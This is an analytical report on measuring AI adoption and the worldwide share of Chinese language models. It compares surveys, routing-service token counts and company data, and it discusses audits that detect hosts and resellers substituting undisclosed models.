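The measured rate of AI use depends on whether firms or jobs are counted equally, because large firms use AI more and employ most of the workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but 56.2 percent of jobs, while those with fewer than 50 make up 95 percent of firms and 26.6 percent of jobs. In the Census results to early October 2026 that Willison charted, 40.7 percent of the largest firms used AI, compared with about 23 percent of those with fewer than 50 employees. Across all size groups, the rate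 is about 23 percent if each firm counts equally and 34 percent if each job does.

Allen thinks the gap most likely comes mainly from differences in the surveys' samples and in the units they count. The Census Bureau's weighted figures for the same winter suggest that weighting accounts for a smaller part of it.

| What the figure covers | Survey | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Firm used AI in a business function, each firm counted equally | Census Bureau | 18 |
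| The same, weighted by employees | Census Bureau | 32 |
| Workers at the firm use AI in their tasks, weighted by employees | Census Bureau | 41 |
| Firm uses language models to generate text, weighted by employees | Atlanta Fed | 54 |
| Firm uses any of seven kinds of AI, weighted by employees | Atlanta Fed | 78 |

Weighting by employees accounts for 14 of the 60 points. Asking about workers' tasks instead of business functions adds another 9 because employees sometimes use AI at firms that haven't formally adopted it (*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*). The Atlanta Fed's list of technologies includes robotics, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, which add 24 points to its figure for language models.

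That leaves a gap of 13 points between the Census figure for workers' tasks and the Atlanta figure for language models. The gap is too large to be due to chance, since the Atlanta survey's 1,032 responses give a margin of error of about 3 points. The Atlanta Fed surveys senior executives, who may know more about their firms than whoever fills in a Census form, but who may also feel pressure to report that their company is using AI. The survey data can't distinguish between these explanations.

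Both numbers are therefore reasonable, but they measure different things, and neither measures how much work AI does. A firm counts as a user whether it has one chatbot subscription or runs coding agents all night. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but that the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

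### Comparing a survey with Microsoft's AI User Share

Microsoft's AI User Share, which scales up data from Windows computers, estimated that 28.3 percent of people aged 15 to 64 in the United States used AI in the second half of 2025. But the Real-Time Population Survey found that about 50 percent of the population used generative AI outside work that November.

Differences in the period covered don't explain the gap. The survey found that 35.2 percent of workers had used generative AI at work in the previous week. If three quarters of working-age Americans are in the labour force, those workers are about 26 percent of the working-age population. Microsoft's figure of 28.3 percent would leave only about 2 percentage points for students, people without jobs, and workers who used AI only at home or less than weekly.

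Some respondents may exaggerate their AI use, and people who agree to take surveys may use more technology than those who don't. But Microsoft's estimate is probably too low, as it also appeared to be when compared with ChatGPT's worldwide user total. Survey respondents can report use on phones and inside other apps, which Microsoft's data doesn't count, though only if they realise that the assistant is AI.

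### Surveys rarely identify the model

None of the official figures above shows which models people or firms use. A statistical office could ask, but many respondents couldn't answer. Suppose 300 of 1,000 clinic workers use a letter-drafting assistant that runs on Qwen, and only 30 of them know this. A perfectly random survey would find that 3 percent of the workers use Qwen, instead of the true 30 percent. The clinic's manager might know the supplier but not the model.

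Surveys of software developers mostly name products, although developers should be better informed about models than most people. DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), from a research programme on software teams, includes a question about how many AI models respondents use at work, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet as examples. ChatGPT is a product that runs many models, while Claude Sonnet is a class of models. Someone who uses ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot could reasonably answer either one or two, since both products may run the same OpenAI model.

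JetBrains surveyed more than 10,000 developers in January 2026, according to AI Prompt Packs. COR Summit's summary of the results says that 29 percent used GitHub Copilot for coding at work, 28 percent ChatGPT, 8 percent Gemini and 7 percent Claude's chatbot. AI Prompt Packs puts Copilot at only 18 percent, tied for second place, but also describes it as the leader, so the 29 percent figure is more credible. JetBrains sells AI coding tools that compete with the ones it asked about. Even if the sample was fair, the survey can't show which version of GPT or Claude the developers' tools were running.

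The results of the State of AI 2026 survey, also of developers, are closer to the split between use and spending on OpenRouter. ChatGPT had the most users, but more developers paid for Claude with their own money, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post on the results.

These surveys usually include whoever chooses to respond. Our World in Data warns that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, are more likely to see the site's annual survey. It also notes that the survey's question about AI use changed in 2026, from the use of AI tools in the "development process" to the use of AI tools or agents in the respondent's "role at work". A developer who used AI only to write emails could have answered no in 2025 and yes in 2026 without changing how they used it.

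### The claim that 80 percent of start-ups use Chinese models

The best-known figure for the use of Chinese models by American start-ups comes from an investor's remark, not a survey. In August 2025, a press article quoted Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm a16z, as saying of entrepreneurs who pitch to the firm that there was "an 80% chance they're using a Chinese open-source model". Readers then repeated the figure as a statistic about all American start-ups.

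The firm's own paper, a16z's *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, applies the 80 percent more narrowly, to "developers building with open source tools". That excludes start-ups that use only closed models, such as GPT or Claude. Casado almost certainly meant the same group, because only someone using an open model would be choosing a Chinese open model.

To get a figure for all start-ups, we have to multiply by the share that use open-weight models at all:

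share using Chinese open models = 0.8 × share using any open-weight model

If 80 percent of the start-ups that use open-weight models use Chinese ones, the share of all start-ups using Chinese open-weight models depends on how many use open-weight models at all. The share is 20 percent if a quarter of start-ups do, 40 percent if half do, and 80 percent only if all do.

Nobody has published a reliable figure for that share. Open-weight models averaged 26.7 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens in the year to November 2025, which would imply 21 percent. That is probably too low, because a start-up that sends most of its work to Claude may still use an open model for some of it. Wiz found that about 52 percent of the organisations it inspected in 2025 had installed a model directly, which would imply 42 percent. But Wiz's customers aren't typical start-ups, and some of those models may have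 been unused. A range of about 20 to 40 percent is therefore reasonable for 2025, though the evidence is weak.

The 80 percent figure is one investor's impression of the companies that came to one firm. The firm's post uses it to argue that America should do more to support open models, and a higher number strengthens that argument. Data from the same summer make the broad version of the claim very hard to believe. In July 2025, Chinese models processed less than 10 percent of the tokens that American companies used on OpenRouter, where open-weight models are easier to try than almost anywhere else. By July 2026 the share was about 60 percent, so many more start-ups may use Chinese models now, but Casado's 2025 remark can't be evidence of that.

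## Identifying the model behind a product

Survey respondents often don't know which model they use, and the product's name may not reveal it. A company can take another firm's open-weight model, train it further and sell it under a new name. Even when usage logs count requests exactly, they may list the wrong model, because a routing service or reseller may record the model a customer requested while the host runs a different one.

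### Products with an undisclosed base model

Cursor, an American company, makes a code editor with an AI assistant. In March 2026 it launched a coding model called Composer 2 to more than a million daily users, according to the investor Tunguz. Cursor didn't mention that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor confirmed this after users spotted references to Kimi and pressed for an explanation. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Moonshot employees who examined the model.

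Cursor apparently had permission, since it held a commercial licence through Fireworks, a hosting company. Lee Robinson, a Cursor executive, played down Kimi's contribution, saying that only about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2 went into the base model and the rest into Cursor's own training.

Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. It used the same copy of Kimi K2.5, but Cursor's own training made up 85 percent of the computing, according to *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026). If both percentages include Moonshot's original training, Cursor's share grew from three times Moonshot's to nearly six times. According to the newsletter article *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor has also begun training models from scratch. A later Composer may therefore not contain any of Kimi, so an analyst would have to check the base model of every version.

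Hosts can also change which model a name refers to. On 29 January 2026, the hosting company Together AI began redirecting requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model from the same developer. Six days earlier, it had redirected an older DeepSeek V3 to DeepSeek V3.1. Together AI published both changes in its changelog, but a customer's program could keep requesting the old name, and a log of those requests would show continued use of a model that the host had stopped running.

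### Changes that hosts don't announce

Hosts have several ordinary reasons to change what they run. A compressed copy needs less memory, and a busy host may send some requests to a variant with spare capacity. A chatbot may route easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large model. A dishonest host can do any of this secretly to save money. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a paper on auditing such services, uses "substitution" for replacing the model on all requests and "dilution" for replacing it on only some.

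Unannounced changes seem to be common. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each of which is one model at one host. They sent each endpoint the letter "x" every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities the model gave its most likely next tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when the model has not changed, so the researchers looked for large, sudden shifts. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. Assuming the endpoints at OpenAI, xAI and Azure were the closed ones, each open-weight endpoint changed about once a year on average, roughly four times as often as a closed one.

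The method can't distinguish a new model from new software or hardware. The researchers asked four hosts about earlier changes. Two didn't reply, and two declined to give details.

Many hosts don't return probabilities, so a follow-up study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), used only the text of the answers. It searched for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens were almost exactly tied. A tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two answers disappears. Over 23 days, 8 of 53 endpoints showed a lasting change, including the Mistral model that Together AI had redirected.

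Some changes are accidental. The same paper cites infrastructure faults at Anthropic in 2025 that went unnoticed for weeks and, at their peak, degraded 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

### A statistical test of identity

Detecting a change doesn't show whether the model was the advertised one to begin with. If the advertised model is open-weight, an auditor can test this by downloading the weights and comparing their output with the service's. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) developed the best-known version of this test in *Model Equality Testing*.

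The auditor chooses a fixed set of prompts, such as 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue. Because a model's answers are partly random, the auditor collects about ten per prompt from the downloaded copy and ten from the service, using the same settings, for a total of about 250 from each.

The next step is to measure how similar the answers are. For two answers to the same prompt, the test counts the positions at which they have the same character. It averages this count over pairs of answers from the reference copy (*A*ref), pairs from the service (*A*service), and pairs with one answer from each (*A*cross). The distance between the two sets is

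distance = *A*ref + *A*service − 2 · *A*cross

If the same model produced both sets, the three averages should be about equal and the distance close to zero. Suppose instead that two reference answers match at 12 positions on average, two answers from the service at 14, and mixed pairs at only 11. The distance is then 12 + 14 − 2 × 11 = 4.

To see whether chance could explain a distance of 4, the auditor mixes all 500 answers, divides them at random into two groups of 250 and recalculates the distance. Repeating this 1,000 times shows how large the distance tends to be by chance. If 8 of the 1,000 random divisions give a distance of 4 or more, the probability of such a result by chance is about 0.8 percent. An auditor who had set a limit of 1 percent would conclude that the service's output differs from the reference copy's.

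In trials with known models and a 5 percent limit on false alarms, the test detected compressed or watermarked copies a median of about 77 percent of the time across cases. It detected every swap between unrelated models, but detected some swaps within Meta's Llama family only about three quarters of the time.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. They accepted two levels of numerical precision as faithful and repeated each test ten times. Eleven endpoints failed. One of Perplexity's endpoints was about as far from Meta's weights as a different company's model would have been. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that no host saw the results before publication.

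### Audits of resold models

OpenAI doesn't offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, so unofficial resellers sell access there, often at a discount. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of these resellers' services in the code for 187 academic papers, and audited eight models at each of three popular services, 24 endpoints in all.

GPT-5 and Gemini can't be downloaded for comparison, so one study used a fingerprinting program. The program sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the model in its database whose usual answers are most similar. At 11 of the 24 endpoints tested (46 percent), the closest match was not the advertised model.

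| Model requested | Closest match | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, from China's Z.ai | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, from China's Alibaba | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, from America's Google | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |

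On test endpoints where the researchers knew which model was running, the program wrongly flagged 3 percent of cases with no substitution and missed 5 percent of substitutions. At the 3 percent rate, it would wrongly flag, on average, fewer than one of 24 endpoints with no substitution. The true error rate could be higher because the trial covered only three kinds of substitution, all chosen to resemble what the audit had found.

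Fraud also doesn't explain all the results in the table. In four of the 11 cases, the match was a larger or newer model from the same developer, which a reseller trying to cut costs would be unlikely to choose. A fingerprinting error or a harmless redirect is at least as likely as fraud in those cases. The two GPT-5 endpoints that resembled a small Chinese model are much more suspicious, though the match was loose. The program can only match endpoints to models in its database, so the real substitute could have been a different model.

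An endpoint can also pass this check and still perform much worse than the official service. All three services' versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model, but they scored about 37 percent on a set of medical exam questions, compared with 84 percent for Google's own API. The services may have used different settings or cut answers short, but the audit doesn't establish the cause.

A second audit suggests that some services send only part of their traffic to a substitute model. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, collected 275 answers per model from each of ten commercial gateways. Their classifier recognised 97 percent of answers from OpenAI's own API as GPT-5. At the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share recognised ranged from 13 to 97 percent and was below 75 percent at four.

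One gateway scored 48 percent. If the classifier never mistook another model for GPT-5, about half of that gateway's answers (48/97) came from the real GPT-5. But the gateway might have made GPT-5 harder to recognise by slightly altering every request, for example by adding its own instructions. Lin and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

### Why honest services fail and dishonest ones pass

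Honest hosts run the same model with different randomness settings, penalties for repeated words or standing instructions. Any of these differences can change the answers enough that the model fails a sensitive test.

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a test of whether a service runs the model it claims to, allowing for differences in settings. The test runs the claimed model locally and measures how unlikely each of the service's answers is under that model. A change of settings shifts the likelihood of most answers together, so the test first adjusts for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers that remain very unlikely and compares that count with what the genuine model produces under 16 to 19 ordinary configurations.

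The researchers tried the test on 26 OpenRouter endpoints that they had reason to think were honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent on each. When a service replaced 10 percent of its answers, the test caught it with 200 requests at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The older test by Gao and colleagues, adjusted to tolerate the same configurations, caught no such services in the settings where the researchers compared the two tests.

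The new test still has weaknesses. In 79 to 99 percent of audits, it flagged an endpoint that openly adds its own instructions. In one setting, it almost never detected when the previous version of Qwen replaced the current one. But its results are mildly reassuring about OpenRouter's token counts, at least for the two models it covered. If any of the 26 endpoints had been sending a tenth of its requests to an unrelated model, the test would probably have flagged it much more often.

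Closed models are harder to check because nobody outside the developer has a reference copy. An auditor can use the developer's official API as the reference, as Zhang and colleagues did, but this can't reveal changes the developer itself makes. People in the countries with the most resellers also often lack access to the official API.

Asking a model what it is doesn't reliably identify it. *Just Ask* (2026), a study that used AI agents to extract models' hidden instructions, found that 11 of 41 models at some point named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. In *STEMMA* (2026), which tested whether models describe themselves consistently, the models that named the wrong company mostly named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. These models had probably learned the names from training text that included other chatbots' answers. A host can also instruct a model to give a false answer. In *Are You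 Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models usually identified themselves as Meta's Llama when instructed to.

Fine-tuning also makes it harder to identify the model a product was built from. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, so their test would almost certainly show that Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5 are different models, but not whether one was built from the other. Fingerprinting programs that ignore small changes are better at recognising a model's family, though they could also fail after enough further training. In Cursor's case, users noticed references to Kimi. A company that removed such traces could keep its base model secret for much longer, unless a contract or law required it to disclose the name.

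### Proof from the hardware

A host could instead use the chip to identify the model, a method called attestation. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area that the machine's owner can't alter. The chip computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one bit of the software or weights changes, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer controls. A customer who checks the signature and compares the hash with a published one can confirm which files the machine loaded.

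Cai and colleagues tried this in 2025 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one Nvidia H100. Using the sealed area reduced the chip's output by less than 3 percent with 64 requests at a time, and by 15 percent with a single request. The technology worked on that small scale with a tolerable loss of output. The main obstacle was adoption, because hosts have to set up the right hardware and offer attestations, and someone has to publish trustworthy hashes for the weights and the software.

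Purely mathematical proofs would not require trusting the chip maker, but they are much slower. Chauvin and colleagues' 2025 paper cites a method that takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters.

Attestation would expose a reseller that ran GLM-4 under the name GPT-5, if OpenAI had published GPT-5's hash. It wouldn't have revealed which base model Composer 2 was built on, because the chip would have confirmed that the machine was running Cursor's file, and a fine-tuned model's hash doesn't resemble the hash of its base.

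### What mislabelling does to country shares

Mislabelling most distorts the measured share of the country with fewer visits. In August 2025, American services had about 93 percent of visits to chatbot websites and Chinese services about 6 percent. If 5 percent of the American visits had gone to products with a Chinese base model, counting by base model would add 4.7 points to the Chinese share, bringing it to nearly 11 percent. If 5 percent of the Chinese visits had gone to products with an American base model, the American share would gain only 0.3 points.

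Whether to make that correction depends on what the figure is for. Composer's revenue goes to an American company, so a study of market shares could reasonably count it as American. But a flaw in Kimi K2.5's weights could affect Composer's million daily users, and a count of Kimi's own customers would not include them.

Resellers also distort the figures. A researcher in China who pays a reseller for GPT-5 but receives GLM-4 will report in a survey that they used an American model, when they used a Chinese one. If the reseller does pass the request to OpenAI, the survey answer is right, but OpenAI may not see that the user is in China.

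The audits are too small to be used to correct national totals. In Zhang and colleagues' sample, three of the 18 endpoints sold as American models resembled Chinese ones, and one of the six sold as Chinese resembled an American one. The sample covered only three resellers, chosen partly for their popularity, and nobody has published how much traffic they carry.

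## Why the measures disagree and how to combine them

Measures of the Chinese share can disagree because they cover different users or models, count in different units, or capture one country's models better than another's. All three differences affected the figures for August 2025, when Chinese services had about 6 percent of visits to chatbot websites and Chinese models had about 16 percent of OpenRouter's tokens. Cumulative downloads from Hugging Face were nearly level, with Chinese models 23 million ahead of American ones.

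### The August 2025 figures

Most of the gap between 16 percent and near parity in downloads comes from closed models, which nobody can download. Over the year to November 2025, Chinese open-weight models averaged 13.0 percent of OpenRouter's weekly tokens and other open-weight models averaged 13.7 percent. Chinese models therefore accounted for about 49 percent of open-weight tokens, close to the parity in downloads.

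The match is partly luck, because the download totals go back to November 2023 and so lag behind current choices. By Lambert and Brand's count, American models led Chinese ones by 80 million downloads at the start of March 2025 and trailed them by 23 million at the start of August. Chinese models therefore gained 103 million more downloads than American ones in those five months, so a count of recent downloads alone would have put China well ahead.

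The gap between 6 and 16 percent, a threefold difference in odds, is harder to attribute to specific causes. Part of it comes from the users, since price matters more to OpenRouter's developers than to visitors of free chatbot sites. The unit of measurement may also matter. If the average request to a Chinese model was 1.5 times as long as other requests, Chinese models had only 11 percent of requests, and the unit explains about half of the ten-point gap. Nobody has published shares of requests for that month, so how much each cause contributed is unknown.

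The Chinese share of worldwide chatbot use was probably higher than 6 percent, because website counts miss phone apps. If Doubao's app already had 3 billion sessions a month that August, the apps of all other services would have needed about 47 billion, or 1.5 billion a day, to keep the Chinese share at 6 percent.

### The same models in tokens, requests and dollars

RAND's series on website visits ends in August 2025, so the same comparison isn't possible for late 2026. OpenRouter's figures for November 2026 allow a cleaner comparison because they measure the same customers in different units.

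The Chinese share of tokens in the last full week of November was between 66 and 93 percent, depending on who made the models grouped as "Others". The upper limit is probably too high. OpenRouter reports that open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens that week, so if nearly all the Chinese tokens came from open-weight models, the range narrows to 66 to 78 percent. The Chinese share of requests a week later was between 44 and 53 percent.

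Chinese models had a much smaller share of spending on OpenRouter than of tokens. Closed models still account for nearly three quarters of spending there, so Chinese open-weight models can account for at most a little over a quarter. Prices imply a similar figure. 金融界's *国内Token日均消耗量2026年6月约500万亿，为2025年12月近4倍* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by CAICT, a Chinese government research academy, gives an average price of 13.46 yuan for Chinese models and about 117.8 yuan for typical foreign ones. If those prices held on OpenRouter, the Chinese models' 66 to 78 percent of tokens would have made up 18 to 29 percent of spending.

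For the same customers, the ratio of Chinese models' usage to that of all other models is more than five times as high in tokens as in dollars. Much of the difference comes from agents. In October the average request from an agentic key carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 from a key that OpenRouter classes as human. In November agentic keys sent 79 percent of the tokens but made 21 percent of the requests and accounted for 54 percent of the spending. Claude Opus 5.5 took 22 percent of spending on writing software to a given design in mid-November, and the leading Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, took 10.1 percent, according to *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026), an article on the Chinese portal China.org.cn.

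Figures from early 2026 agree less well. In January, Chinese models accounted for 72.7 percent of the tokens processed by OpenRouter's leading open models. Open-weight models had processed 31 percent of all tokens in early December. Together, these figures suggest that Chinese models had about 23 percent of all tokens, but the CNBC figure for February was 6 to 13 percent. The January figure covers only the ten largest open models each month, which may explain some of the difference, but the rest is unexplained.

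### OpenRouter's share of the world's tokens

OpenRouter processed about 36 trillion tokens a day in the last full week of November 2026. To turn that into a share of world use, we need totals for China and for everywhere else, and both are uncertain.

Official Chinese figures for daily token use in June 2026 differ by a factor of nearly three. 人民日报's *截至今年6月，中国日均词元调用量已突破五百万亿* (2026), an article about a plan from the industry ministry, gives more than 500 trillion tokens. IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量，截至6月日均词元调用量超175万亿* (2026) reports more than 175 trillion, a figure from the ministry's research institute. The lower figure can't cover all use, because ByteDance's Doubao models alone processed more than 180 trillion tokens a day that month, according to 证券时报's *两年增长1500倍，豆包大模型，最新发布* (2026).

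The higher number is also doubtful, because use would have had to grow 3.6-fold in three months from the March total of 140 trillion reported in 人民网's *日均词元调用量增长超千倍 我国智能经济增长态势强劲* (2026). By comparison, Doubao's use grew a little over tenfold in a year, or about 1.8-fold a quarter. The March and June totals are probably defined differently. In mid-November, 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "over 500 trillion", apparently repeating the June figure.

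Outside China, the best recent number is for Google's API, which Rijo puts at about 46 trillion tokens a day in October. Google (2025) and Google's *Q1 2026 earnings call* (2026) described earlier figures, of 7 billion and 16 billion tokens a minute, as direct API use by customers. If Rijo's number counts the same thing, O'Shei is probably wrong to suspect that much of it came from Google's own products. OpenAI's API processed 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025. If it has grown as fast as Google's, it now processes about 39 trillion.

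These figures give a minimum for the world total. Doubao's 180 trillion tokens, the roughly 20 trillion that OpenRouter sends to other Chinese models, and the two American APIs' 85 trillion add up to about 285 trillion, of which OpenRouter would have 13 percent. The true total must be larger, because it also includes ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and the AI summaries in Google Search. As a high estimate, China's 500 trillion could have kept growing at the pace CAICT reported, fourfold in six months, and reached about 1,600 trillion by November. If the rest of the world used the same amount, OpenRouter's share would be 1 percent. A share between 2 and 5 percent seems most likely.

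OpenRouter's share of the tokens that outside customers buy through APIs must be higher than its share of all tokens. Customers of China's public clouds used 1,944 trillion tokens in 2025, an average of 5.3 trillion a day. Even if December's rate was three times that average, public clouds carried about 16 trillion of the roughly 130 trillion tokens a day that CAICT's growth figure implies for that month. Most of the Chinese total therefore comes from companies using AI in their own products, and those tokens would not pass through a routing service.

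### Which Chinese shares are possible

A measure with such low coverage rules out almost nothing by itself. Suppose OpenRouter handles 3.6 percent of the world's tokens and 72 percent of those go to Chinese models. Its traffic to Chinese models is then 2.6 percent of world use, and its traffic to other models is 1 percent. Chinese models could handle all of the remaining 96.4 percent or none of it, so their share of world use could be anywhere from about 3 to 99 percent.

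Estimates of the national totals narrow this considerably. The table lists the minimum totals first, then larger ones. The last column uses the coverage formula to show how much better OpenRouter would have to cover Chinese models than others to record a Chinese share of 66 to 78 percent.

| Chinese models (trillion tokens a day) | Other models | OpenRouter's share of all tokens | True Chinese share | Coverage of Chinese models ÷ coverage of others |
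|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 85 | 13% | 70% | 0.8–1.5 |
| 500 | 250 | 5% | 67% | 1.0–1.8 |
| 500 | 500 | 4% | 50% | 1.9–3.5 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 2% | 33% | 3.9–7.1 |
| 1,600 | 1,600 | 1% | 50% | 1.9–3.5 |

If Chinese models process 500 trillion tokens a day, OpenRouter overstates their worldwide share whenever all other models together process more than about 260 trillion. This is quite likely, because 260 trillion is only three times the estimate for Google's and OpenAI's APIs. A true share between a third and two thirds fits the evidence best, but that range depends on guesses about non-Chinese use that nobody can currently check.

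It is also a share of all kinds of tokens. 证券时报 names video generation as one cause of Doubao's growth, and generating a clip can use many tokens without anyone asking a question, so the range isn't comparable to shares of chatbot users.

### Comparing three companies' country data

Company data on individual countries seem to agree better. Murugan and colleagues scored 141 countries by how much of their workers' time AI could save, using each country's mix of jobs. They then tested whether the score predicted the usage figures that Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft publish.

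| Company data | Countries | Variation the job score explains |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude conversations per working-age person, February 2026 | 114 | 77% |
| OpenAI, rank by ChatGPT messages per person, 2025 | 88 | 81% |
| Microsoft, AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | 106 | 61% |

All three data sets show more AI use in countries where more people do office work. The fifth of countries with the highest job scores averaged the 86.5th percentile in OpenAI's ranking, and the fifth with the lowest scores averaged the 14.9th. However, income and the share of white-collar jobs predict all three measures just as well without the job score. The companies' data therefore agree mainly that rich countries with many office workers use more AI.

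Murugan and colleagues compared each data set with their score, not with the other two. Two measures can both follow a third closely and still differ a good deal from each other. If their correlations with the third are *a* and *b*, the correlation between them must lie in the range

*a*·*b* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

Anthropic's figures have a correlation of about 0.88 with the job score, and Microsoft's have a correlation of about 0.78 (the square roots of 0.77 and 0.61). If both sets of figures covered the same countries, the correlation between them could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.98. Anyone could calculate the actual value from the published data.

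The measures differ most clearly in how much they vary between countries. A rise of 0.10 in the job score goes with twelve times as much Claude use per person but only about 20 more percentage points in Microsoft's measure, which is a threefold difference if the figure rises from 10 to 30 percent. Claude may be more popular in rich countries than other chatbots are. Anthropic also counts conversations, so a country with heavy users scores higher than one with the same number of light users.

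Individual countries can be far from the pattern. The United Arab Emirates has a lower job score than the United States (0.281 against 0.323), which would predict a Microsoft figure about 9 points below the US figure, but the actual figure was 39 points above it. The job data don't cover China, where the company figures are weakest, so the comparison can't test them there.

### When agreement is weak evidence

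Agreement between measures is convincing only if they would go wrong for different reasons. Suppose each of three measures has a 20 percent chance of ranking two countries in the wrong order. All three will be wrong together 0.8 percent of the time if their errors are independent, but 20 percent of the time if the errors all come from one shared flaw. In that case, the second and third measures add nothing to the first.

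The three companies' data all miss some of the same usage, such as a person using Doubao or an employee using Qwen on a company server. If people in one country send 50 million requests a day, 20 million of them through Doubao, and people in an equally large country send 40 million, none through Doubao, all three datasets could wrongly rank the second country higher.

The same caution applies to downloads and derivatives, which both come from Hugging Face, and to website panels and desktop telemetry, which both miss phone apps. Comparing very different kinds of measures has been more useful. QuestMobile's app counts showed that Microsoft's estimate of an 89 percent share for DeepSeek in China was wrong, and surveys showed that Microsoft's estimate for the United States was probably too low.

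### Estimating one country's use

An analyst who wants to know Chinese models' share of use in a single country can avoid many of these problems by estimating consumer chat, business use through APIs, and self-hosting separately. Each has its own best measurement method and likely bias. The example below uses invented numbers for an imaginary country with 20 million adults.

In a random survey about consumer chat, 40 percent of adults had used a chatbot in the last month, with a margin of error of 3 points, so there are 7.4 to 8.6 million users. In a panel that covers both apps and websites, 10 percent of chatbot users mainly use a Chinese one. The analyst thinks the panel captures these users at between half the rate of other users and the same rate. The ratio of these users to other users is therefore between 1 to 9 and 2 to 9, which makes their true share 10 to 18 percent, or about 0.7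 to 1.6 million people.

For business APIs, a routing service records 50 billion tokens a day from customers with billing addresses in the country, 30 billion for Chinese models and 20 billion for others. Interviews with buyers suggest that the service carries 10 to 30 percent of API traffic to Chinese models but only 2 to 5 percent of traffic to other models, because large companies buy American models directly. Dividing the recorded tokens by these percentages gives daily totals of 100 to 300 billion tokens for Chinese models and 400 billion to 1 trillion for others. On these estimates, the Chinese share is between about 9 percent (100 of 1,100 billion) and 43 percent (300 of 700 billion).

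According to a survey, 800 to 1,200 firms self-host a model, on either their own or rented machines. In an inventory of some of those machines, 60 percent mainly run a Chinese model. The firms that allow inspections may be unusual, so the analyst widens this to 50 to 70 percent, which gives 400 to 840 firms.

| Part of use (invented figures) | Unit | Chinese share before correction | Chinese share after correction |
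|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer chat | People | 10% | 10–18% |
| Business API | Tokens | 60% | 9–43% |
| Self-hosting | Firms | 60% | 50–70% |

The corrected range for business APIs does not include the routing service's raw figure of 60 percent, so a report that gave only that figure would have been wrong under every assumption the analyst considered reasonable.

The three rows have different units, so adding them or averaging their percentages would be meaningless. To combine them, the analyst should convert them to a common unit and state the conversion. For example, if each self-hosting firm processes 5 to 50 million tokens a day, Chinese models on firms' own systems process 2 to 42 billion tokens a day. Adding self-hosting to API use gives a Chinese share of business tokens of 9 to 46 percent. Including consumer chat would also require the average number of tokens per chatbot user.

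The bounds also show which missing number matters most. If the American developers and their cloud partners disclosed that they processed 600 billion API tokens a day for customers in the country, the API range would shrink from 9–43 percent to 14–33 percent. A more precise survey of chatbot users would not narrow that range.

### Methods from official statistics

Statistical offices often have to count populations that no single list covers. One method compares two overlapping lists. If the lists contain *n*1 and *n*2 members and *m* appear on both, the estimated population is

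*N* = *n*1 · *n*2 / *m*

Suppose an internet scan finds 1,000 organisations with a self-hosted model, a security firm's inventory lists 500, and 50 are on both lists. The scan found a tenth of the organisations in the inventory, so it probably found a tenth of all organisations with a self-hosted model, which would make the total about 10,000.

This works only if being on one list doesn't change the chance of being on the other. For self-hosted models it almost certainly does, because companies that pay a security firm tend to close the exposed servers that a scan would find. If that cut the overlap from 50 to 5, the estimate would rise to 100,000 with no change in the real number. A third list would help detect the problem. The lists would also need to cover the same period and share an identifier, since a scan records an internet address and an inventory records a customer's name.

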